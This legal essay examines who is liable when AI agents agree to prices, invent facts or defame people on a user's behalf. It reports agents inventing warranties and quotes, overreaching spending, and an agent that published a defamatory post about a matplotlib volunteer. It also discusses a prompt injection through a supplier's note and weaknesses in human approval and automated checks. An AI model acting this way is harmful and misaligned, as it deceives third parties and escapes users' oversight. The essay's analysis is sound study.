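Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the case about trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange using a program written by a man called Boonen. He had set it to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether (another cryptocurrency) when the exchange had too few orders. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine caused such a shortage. Quoine's system then forced two customers who had traded with borrowed money to close their positions, and bought ether for them at the best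 available price, which was Boonen's. Quoine later cancelled the trades.

The majority of the court found no mistake about the terms of the contracts. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the programs had traded at the prices they were programmed to accept. The majority also considered whether B2C2 knew of a mistake, based on what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit this. The courts found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

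The next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about what he took to be a major breakdown of its database. The majority gave the email little weight because the trades had already happened. A dissenting judge thought it showed what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded. On that basis, the judge would have cancelled the trades.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that the majority's test suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. With a language model, nobody at the garage or its provider would have chosen $14,000, and the garage's owner may have told the agent only to keep the diary full. If the court asked what any of them foresaw about this price, it would nearly always find that they foresaw nothing, and the user would lose. An exception would be a garage that told its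 agent to start at ten times the normal price in case another program accepted.

The dissenting judge's test is easier to apply, because a court can see that $14,000 is absurd for a brake repair without knowing how either agent works. It also fits better with article 8, under which the garage can lose because of what it should have known. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to infer a party's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

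According to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how the consumer, the provider and the trader should share the risk when an agent exceeds a spending limit. In an online purchase, the consumer must explicitly acknowledge that they have to pay, usually by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can take even this basic step for them.

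*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes making each grant of authority verifiable, so that the other party has less need to rely on apparent authority. The garage's software could check a digital credential before accepting a booking. If the credential allowed repairs up to $600, the garage couldn't reasonably rely on an acceptance at $1,400. If it allowed $1,500, the user would find it hard to deny the agent's authority. But the garage could also learn the user's limit this way. Even if the credential only confirmed or rejected a proposed price, the garage's software could try $1,000, then $900, and keep going down until one was confirmed.

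Busch suggests that the law might require a human to confirm again above a certain value or for certain types of product. This could work for a human receptionist as well as for software. If the garage texted the price to the user and the user replied "yes", the garage would have the user's own agreement to $1,400 and wouldn't have to rely on what the agent had said.

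## False statements and damaging remarks

The agent could text the user to confirm the $1,400, but it has already told the receptionist that the car is under warranty and that the previous garage faked its inspection reports. Refusing the price wouldn't undo either remark.

A person who spreads a falsehood usually has to pay for the harm only if they were dishonest or careless, whereas a promise can bind even someone who was honest and careful, because the other side could reasonably rely on it.

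*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The organisers could base their demand on the agent's promise alone. If the agent had instead told them falsely that Heyneman had advised three presidents, they would have had to show that he was at fault and that they had lost something by believing it.

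### What the other side has to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must show about the speaker's knowledge or care |
|---|---|
| Broken promise | Nothing, once the promise binds the speaker |
| Deceit (fraud) | The speaker knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true |
| Negligent misstatement | The speaker owed a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care to be accurate |
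| Defamation of a private person or business (United States) | The speaker was usually at least negligent about the truth |
| Defamation of a public figure (United States) | The speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which lawyers call "actual malice" |
| Defamation (England) | Usually nothing, but the speaker can escape liability by proving that the statement was true |

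In deceit and negligent misstatement, the claimant must also have relied on the statement and suffered a loss. The Business Insider journalist's agent invented competitors' prices, but the internet company's representative offered no discount, so the company would have had nothing to claim for. In defamation, the person whose reputation suffers need not have heard the words, as long as somebody else did.

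*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American defamation law moved from strict liability to liability based on fault. When software produces the words, Dickinson looks for fault in the people involved, not in the software.

### When a friend makes the call

If a friend had phoned the garage and lied, the friend would be liable for the lie. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a free course text, summarises when the person who sent the friend is also liable.

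Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a wrong that the agent commits with actual authority or that the principal later ratifies. This covers a user who knows the car isn't under warranty but tells the friend to say it is.

Section 7.08 covers an agent who uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a wrong. In H2O's example, a seller tells customers that someone will help sell a bike, and the helper claims that the bike is made of vibranium, a fictional metal. The seller is liable for the fraud even without knowing about the lie. English law is similar. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a firm of solicitors liable for its clerk's fraud on a client, even though the clerk acted for his own benefit.

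Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for carelessly choosing, training, keeping or supervising an agent. H2O gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver knowing that the driver always wears a blindfold at the wheel.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) classes careless hiring and supervision as primary liability, because the principal is liable for their own fault. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, which is a problem when the agent is software. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) confirms that a program isn't a legal agent. A program also can't commit a wrong, because it has no dishonest mind and owes nobody a duty of care, so there is no wrong for which the user could be vicariously liable. Careless supervision doesn't raise this problem, because the carelessness is the user's own.

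Employers have wider liability, which covers any wrong an employee commits within the scope of employment. But under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employee is someone whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. The garage's customer chose the errand but had little say in how the agent spoke.

A court could avoid the question of vicarious liability by treating the agent as a tool and its statements as the user's own. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach to hacking in August 2026. According to Techdirt, it ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the federal hacking law covers, though deciding which person can be difficult.

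Treating the agent as a tool helps the garage enforce a promise, but it helps much less when the agent lies. The user then counts as the speaker, but one who didn't know what they were saying, so it is hard to call them dishonest.

### Knowledge divided between two people

English judges disagreed about a similar problem for more than a century. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), an owner's agent told a prospective tenant that nothing was objectionable about a house. The owner knew there was a brothel next door but didn't know what the agent had said, and the agent didn't know about the brothel. Most of the judges refused to treat this as fraud. Two years later, in *Fuller v Wilson*, another court held a principal liable for an agent's innocent statement. An appeal court reversed that decision, but only because the buyer hadn't relied on the statement.

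The Court of Appeal settled the point for individuals in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). Strain was selling a bungalow through estate agents. One of them, Skinner, told a couple called Armstrong that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The bungalow had already subsided four times. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but he didn't know Skinner was making it.

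The Armstrongs argued that a principal and an agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud. The court disagreed because fraud requires dishonesty, and neither man had been dishonest. The result would have been different if Strain had deliberately kept Skinner ignorant so that Skinner would mislead a buyer.

In the trial of *Armstrong v Strain*, Mr Justice Devlin distinguished two ways of knowing a fact. Someone may have heard it once and "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain", or may be fully conscious of it. Only conscious knowledge is enough for deceit.

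An AI agent has, at most, pigeon-holed knowledge, meaning that it can retrieve a fact without being conscious of it. Suppose the agent has access to service records showing that the warranty ended in March, but tells the garage that the warranty is still running. An outsider can detect the contradiction. The grading instructions in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) require each factual claim an agent makes to a customer to be checked against the relevant policy. An invented fee, deadline or technical limitation counts as false however politely the agent phrases it, while steering the customer or leaving something out does not. A court could check the warranty statement against the records in the same way. This would show that the agent had access to the truth, but not that anybody consciously knew the statement was false.

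The definition of fraud also works badly for software because it includes statements that the speaker makes without believing them. If software has no beliefs, a literal reading of the definition would make every factual mistake it made fraudulent. The definition assumes a speaker like Skinner, who could have believed what he said. A court would do better to ask what the user and the provider knew.

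Companies have less protection than Strain did. Singleton, one of the appeal judges, observed that if an officer of a company writes something untrue while many of its other officers know the facts, a court may well find that the officer was reckless. A company could face a similar argument if its AI agent contradicts the company's own records.

The Armstrongs' barrister also wanted to argue negligence, but an earlier Court of Appeal decision prevented this. The House of Lords removed that obstacle in 1963, so a buyer in their position today could claim for a careless misstatement without proving fraud.

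### Air Canada's chatbot

The Canadian ruling against Air Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was about carelessness of this kind. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after travel.

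Moffatt bought flights for $794.98 and $845.38 (Canadian) after an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Air Canada later refused the refund. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon.

To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a "remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

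The ruling applies only partly to the garage's customer. Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and a consumer, but in the garage example the consumer's agent misinforms the business. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own policies and could correct its answers, whereas the user can't retrain the agent. But the user is the obvious person to ask about the warranty on their car, so the garage has good reason to believe what a caller says on the user's behalf.

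*Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial, but expected many similar cases.

Two later rulings also concerned companies whose own systems had produced the words. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that the Regional Court of Munich had temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers, which its AI summaries had linked to scams and subscription traps. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words because, unlike ordinary search results, they made new statements. Google composes its search summaries and publishes them under its own name, whereas on a phone call the provider's software composes the words but speaks for the user. The court's reasoning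 could therefore support a claim against either the provider or the user.

OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in 2025. Lambert recounts in *Defamation in the AI Age* that ChatGPT told the journalist Fred Riehl that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding and embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The court found no fault by OpenAI and no harm to Walters. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he hadn't believed the claim. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) considers these grounds fairly conventional but thinks the case raises wider questions about disclaimers. A receptionist who mistakes a synthetic voice for a customer's hasn't seen a disclaimer.

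### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a person, apparently without anyone approving the words. The target describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026).

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. He and the other volunteers were receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they had begun to require that a human who understood the code vouch for each one. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

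The agent then researched his past work and personal information and published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear that AI would replace him. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments that he saw took the agent's side. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh but that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

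The user who operated the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the user said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the changes. It also had instructions to blog often about its work and respond to discussions. When it told the user about a comment, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

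The operator described the supervision as "five to ten word replies" and did not review the post before the agent published it. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out the word "not".

A separate file defined the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

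Nobody can confirm this account, because the operator is anonymous and the only activity records are on GitHub, the site where the dispute took place. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, Shambaugh cites 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack about eight hours in.

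Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. His posts about the operator don't mention a legal claim, and he chose not to publish the clues he had found about the operator's identity. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes the attack as "agentic cyberbullying" and notes how much privacy he gave up by speaking about it.

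If Shambaugh had sued for defamation, a court would probably have treated much of the post as opinion, because it can't easily be proved or disproved that a reviewer felt insecure. But the court could have checked the agent's claim that he had hidden other bots' comments, and any invented details about his work.

The operator would be much easier to fault than the user in the garage example. The operator gave the agent a public blog, told it to respond without asking, and didn't read the result. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional" but kept it running for six days after the attack. The post stayed online even after the agent published an apology. Shambaugh could argue that the operator ratified the attack by leaving the post up, although the comment about professionalism sounds more like disapproval.

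Yao uses the matplotlib case to show that an interaction can change character as it goes on. At the start, the operator set a goal and left the agent to choose the steps. If an agent later departs from any plan its user could reasonably have endorsed, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the comparison DeMott rejected for computer programs. The comparison doesn't fit this case very well, because under section 7.07 an employee leaves the scope of employment only by pursuing an independent course that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. This agent was blogging about its work, as instructed, and trying to get its code accepted.

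### The false warranty

Suppose the call to the garage was the user's first with the agent, and nothing had warned them that it might invent facts. The user didn't authorise the statement about the warranty and wasn't dishonest. Even if they knew that the warranty had expired, they could rely on *Armstrong v. Strain* to defend a deceit claim, because they didn't know what the agent was saying. A negligence claim would probably fail too, unless a careful person would have mentioned the warranty before asking for a brake repair, which seems a lot to expect.

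The garage may still have a remedy against an innocent user. Courts often let a party cancel a contract it made because of an important false statement, even one made honestly. If the garage took the job expecting the manufacturer to pay, it might be able to refuse the repair.

Now suppose the user had read transcripts of two earlier calls, one in which the agent invented a competitor's quote and another in which it invented a medical appointment to get an earlier slot. The user said "yes" to the garage call anyway and didn't tell the agent to stick to the facts. This user is more like the person who hires the blindfolded driver, because they had seen this agent make things up. That is a much stronger warning than having read that language models make mistakes.

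The garage could claim that the user was careless, but it would have to prove a loss. If its staff spent three hours, at $60 an hour, on a warranty claim that the manufacturer rejected, it lost $180. The $1,400 wouldn't be part of that loss if the user still owed it under the contract.

The user would be in more serious trouble if they had left out the warranty's expiry date hoping the agent would again invent something useful. Strain escaped liability because he hadn't kept Skinner ignorant on purpose, but this user would have kept the agent ignorant deliberately. Fraud also covers people who don't care whether a statement is true. The garage would find the user's state of mind hard to prove, though, because a user who says nothing leaves little evidence of why.

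### The accusation against the previous garage

The previous garage didn't rely on anything the agent said, so its natural claim is for defamation. Courts commonly presume that a spoken accusation of dishonesty in business causes harm. In the United States, the garage would still normally have to show that the user was at fault. In England, it wouldn't have to show carelessness if the court treated the words as the user's own. But it would have to show that the words caused, or were likely to cause, serious financial loss, which a single remark to one receptionist rarely does.

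*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write the text, and so might be responsible if the text is defamatory. But that person can't necessarily foresee that the agent will accuse a business of fraud. A request to arrange a brake repair gives the agent no reason to discuss another garage's honesty, and a user with no earlier warning would probably not be negligent.

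The user who had read about the invented quote and appointment could expect another convenient falsehood, perhaps about prices or the car. It is less clear that they could expect the agent to attack another business. The previous garage would have a much better case if the transcripts showed the agent insulting competitors to win a discount.

It would also have a better case if the user had told the agent "I think the last place faked my inspection reports". The agent would then have turned the user's suspicion into a statement of fact, and a careful person might have asked the agent to keep it private. If the user told the agent to repeat the accusation, the user would be responsible much as if they had given the message to a friend.

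If the agent's summary didn't mention the accusation, a user who said "great, thanks" after the call wouldn't normally have ratified it. The previous garage would therefore need evidence of what the user knew beforehand. According to *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for libel and hopes to prove actual malice partly with what a chatbot allegedly revealed about its maker. The calling agent's account of what its user knew would be equally doubtful evidence, because the model could invent an admission by the user, just as it can invent a warranty.

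Yao wants courts to rely mainly on the log of exchanges between the user and the agent. In the garage case, the log would show whether the user had ever mentioned the inspection reports, and the transcripts of earlier calls would show what the agent usually said. If the user had received those transcripts but never opened them, the previous garage would have to persuade the court that a careful user would have read them.

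## Whether people check what they approve

Many people would never open the transcript of an old call, and some may not read the prompt before approving a new one. The garage's customer said "yes" when the agent asked "Shall I call the garage and arrange the brake repair?" They may have thought about what "arrange" could involve, or they may have tapped the button out of habit, as they had tapped a dozen others that day. If users are responsible only for what they approved, it matters whether they considered the request before saying "yes".

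### An experiment with three permission designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The scripted assistant sorted their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and calling the airport to confirm the flight.

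Each participant used one of three designs:

- Under step-by-step approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- Under automated review, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and asked 44 people about the other ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- Under user-written rules, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

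| Design | Overreach prompts that people approved | Overreach actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

The higher approval rate among people who wrote rules (66.8%, against 40.3%) doesn't show that writing rules made them more willing to approve overreach. They saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask me first". Anyone who was sure they didn't want the assistant to read their messages could choose "never", and the prompt figures then didn't count their refusal.

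Suppose 40 of 100 people would let an assistant buy a lounge pass and 60 wouldn't. If 30 of those 60 choose "never" for spending, only 70 people see the prompt and 40 of them approve it. The approval rate rises from 40% to 57% without anyone changing their mind. In the experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, while "do it automatically" rules let 15 through, so the rules probably removed more refusals than approvals from the prompts.

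The last column of the table avoids this problem by counting all seven overreach actions for every participant, and the gap there is still about 20 percentage points. The rules therefore protected people less well than step-by-step approval, but the experiment can't show that writing rules was the reason, because the designs also differed in when people decided and how many prompts they saw. Yan also later recruited some of the people who wrote rules, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among participants recruited earlier.

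One likely reason is that participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the assistant was about to act. Nearly half of the participants then approved at least one action they had earlier said an assistant should never take. They may have stopped paying attention, or changed their minds when they saw the particular case. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so this feeling did not reliably indicate how much overreach they stopped.

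The request to call the airport most resembles the garage example. Of the 109 people who saw it, 98 approved it, a higher rate than for any other overreach action. A call to confirm a flight sounds harmless, and the participants never heard what the assistant said during the call.

Yan's figures also don't show how many people approved a prompt without reading it. Someone who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and allows it has authorised the purchase, even if they hadn't asked for it. The garage's customer, by contrast, never saw a prompt that mentioned $1,400.

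### What a high approval rate can hide

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses all ten and approves 99% of the requests, while a reviewer who catches only one approves 99.9%. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the first reviewer stops ten times as many dangerous requests.

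Testing whether people check what they approve requires knowing which requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

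The decline over a session is much better evidence of habit than the approval rate. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that was as true early in a session as late in it, so it doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It had a product to promote and chose which tests to report, though the decline fits what many users say about themselves.

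Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. The rejection rates don't show which explanation is right.

### When nobody sees a prompt

Sometimes the user has turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so the user had no prompt to read. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

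A prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Approving an agent's phone call is similar, except that the user can't check beforehand what the agent will say, as a programmer could by opening the file.

These counts suggest that inattentive users aren't the main cause of the damage. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI model contributed to the damage in 168 reports, and the software that carries out its commands contributed in 218. The counts don't show how often user review fails, because people usually report disasters and not the thousands of prompts that worked.

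A user who switches off approval prompts has decided to accept actions they won't see, usually to save time. That decision is a stronger reason to hold them responsible for the agent's ordinary mistakes than a reflexive "yes", especially if the setting carried a clear warning. The reason is weaker if the provider had worn them down with hundreds of prompts about harmless actions.

### What programmers say about their own habits

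Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

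About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain wider access to the computer. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it is another reason a high approval rate need not mean carelessness.

But people can give a risky request extra attention only if they notice the risk. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, even though these were meant to be obvious. The customer had much less warning from the garage prompt, since arranging a repair is an ordinary errand and the expensive part came later.

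The survey relied on self-reports, which may be flattering, and its respondents knew far more about software than most people who would use an agent to book a repair. But the problem is old. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of web browser warnings and other security messages, mostly from the 2010s, which found that a message's design affects how people respond and that repetition can make them pay less attention.

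Approving two calls a month is unlikely to make a user tired of prompts. But the same agent may also ask about emails, payments and files all day, with the same button each time. A user who is used to tapping "yes" for a calendar entry may do the same for a negotiation.

### Judges who approve search warrants

People with training and a legal duty to check can approve requests quickly too. Police officers in Utah apply for most search warrants online, and the system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications made between March 2017 and January 2020.

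Judges approved more than 93% of the applications at the first attempt and more than 98% eventually. The median review took just over three minutes, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Judges spent hardly any more time on long applications than on short ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the length of the documents with likely reading speeds and concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the applications they approved.

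Utah's judiciary rejects the study's methods and some of its data. It said the researchers hadn't made the corrections it suggested before publication, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary's own records show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

An average of 12 minutes is compatible with many quick approvals, because a few very long reviews raise the mean but barely affect the median. In the researchers' own data, half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, but the mean was about nine minutes after they removed 17 extreme cases. This doesn't answer the judiciary's complaint about errors in the data.

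As with Claude Code, nobody knows how many requests deserved a refusal. Police officers have reason to send only applications that are likely to succeed. The judges also spent a median of nearly seven minutes on applications they refused and less than three on those they approved. They may have checked quickly and slowed down when something looked wrong, rather than simply approving everything.

If many judges spend only three minutes on a warrant to search someone's home, it seems harsh to call a car owner unusually careless for answering a ten-word question in a few seconds. But the comparison doesn't excuse the car owner from the consequences, because an approval often has legal effect however briefly the person considered it. A judge's quick signature doesn't by itself invalidate a warrant, for example, and the police can still act on it.

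### The duty to read

Contract law takes the same approach to signatures. In *L'Estrange v Graucob*, an English case from 1934, a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. When the machine didn't work properly, the court held her to a printed term that prevented her from claiming compensation. American lawyers call this principle the "duty to read". It doesn't make people read, but somebody who signs a document usually can't escape its terms by saying they hadn't read it. Courts make exceptions, for example when the other side lied about what the document said.

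The rule protects the other party, who relied on the signature. It is also reasonably fair to the signer, who could have read the terms. If the agent had asked "Shall I arrange the brake repair for up to $1,400?", a customer who tapped "yes" without noticing the figure would have little reason to complain.

The actual prompt didn't mention a price, and the agent accepted the $1,400 later, on the call. Even a user who read the prompt carefully before tapping "yes" could not have learned the price from it.

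A customer who read the prompt carefully might still have noticed that it set no limit, and could have added one. The provider or the garage could compare the "yes" to a form signed in blank, but that argument depends on whether an ordinary user would have realised that "arrange" let the agent agree to any price. The garage also had no signature to rely on, unlike the seller of the cigarette machine.

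American courts are more lenient toward users when a website hides its terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to licence terms they would have seen only by scrolling past a download button. A provider might have a similar problem if customers had to click a link to learn that its agent could accept any price. The customer's "yes" might then count as agreement to the call but not to the hidden warning. This would help the customer more against the provider than against the garage, which had no part in designing the prompt.

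The duty to read doesn't cover improvised words even when the user has a live transcript, because the user can read each sentence only after the garage has heard it. Requiring users to follow the transcript and interrupt would impose a duty to supervise, which is far more demanding than reading a page before signing it.

### Approval as a token gesture

European data-protection law gives less weight to quick approvals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. In guidance adopted in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities warned organisations not to avoid this rule by adding a person who merely confirms the computer's decisions. The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

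By that standard, loan refusals don't become human decisions when a bank employee confirms every one without looking at it. Many approvals of AI agents' actions would be similar. The garage's customer had the authority to stop the call, but the prompt contained nothing about the price, and the customer may not have thought about it.

But the guidance protects the person affected by the decision, and the duty falls on the organisation that uses the computer. It would fit better if a landlord's AI agent phoned prospective tenants and rejected some, and the landlord approved every rejection without reading it. A rejected tenant could then argue that no human had really decided. The garage's customer is in the landlord's position, because they used the agent and gave the approval.

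Even if a court ignored the customer's "yes", the customer might still have to keep the booking. They could prove that they tapped the button out of habit, but that would show only that nobody had reviewed the price, and section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't require anyone to review it.

A rule that cancelled careless approvals would also reward carelessness. If two users said yes to the same prompt, only the one who had read it would owe the garage money, and the garage couldn't tell them apart.

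Token involvement is more useful in a dispute between the user and the provider. A provider may say that it acted responsibly because it asked before every call. But if its own tests show that people miss most dangerous requests after 50 prompts, it can't easily present the next prompt as an effective safeguard. The user could then argue more strongly that the provider should have enforced a limit in software.

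### Letting software judge what the user agreed to

Replacing prompts with an automated check doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's check is meant to determine whether the user authorised an action. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is stricter than the law of agency, which recognises implied authority.

Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the software correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the record of earlier changes.

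A check on the garage call could make the same mistake. It could detect that $1,400 is far above the quote and still pass it as covered by "arrange the brake repair." Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. That is reasonable for an expert who understands the command, but a car owner can't review a price unless someone tells them what it is.

### Prompts that state consequences

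Better approval prompts can help people notice what they are agreeing to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given.

In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

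Each group of 20 volunteers saw one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third and also explained their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor.

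| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly seems to have helped, but it is less certain that stating the consequence helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by about eight percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range was from a reduction of nearly 20 points to an increase of about four.

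The better prompts also had drawbacks. People took about twice as long over the last prompt as over the first, and they refused slightly more safe requests. An extra 17 seconds is trivial before an expensive repair, but a user who had to spend it on every email would soon stop reading the prompts. Violations were far more common in the experiment than in ordinary use, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the statement of consequences did no better than the log.

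The garage prompt could do the same. Before the call, it could read, "The assistant may agree to a price that you will have to pay. You mentioned a quote of $600." That prompt only warns about a risk, but a second one, shown after the garage had made its offer, could state a known consequence, which is closer to what the volunteers saw.

Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their prompts from a separate record of the agent's actions, because an agent can describe its own work incorrectly. For a phone call, the provider could use the transcript, which might reveal a deposit that the agent left out of its summary, but not a price that the speech recognition software transcribed incorrectly.

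### Setting a limit before the call

A spending limit fixes in advance how much an agent can spend, so it doesn't depend on how alert the user is later. Yan's participants couldn't set one. They had to choose a single rule for all spending, and 31 of the 35 chose "ask me first". Yan suggests narrower rules based on the amount, the recipient or the purpose, but didn't test them.

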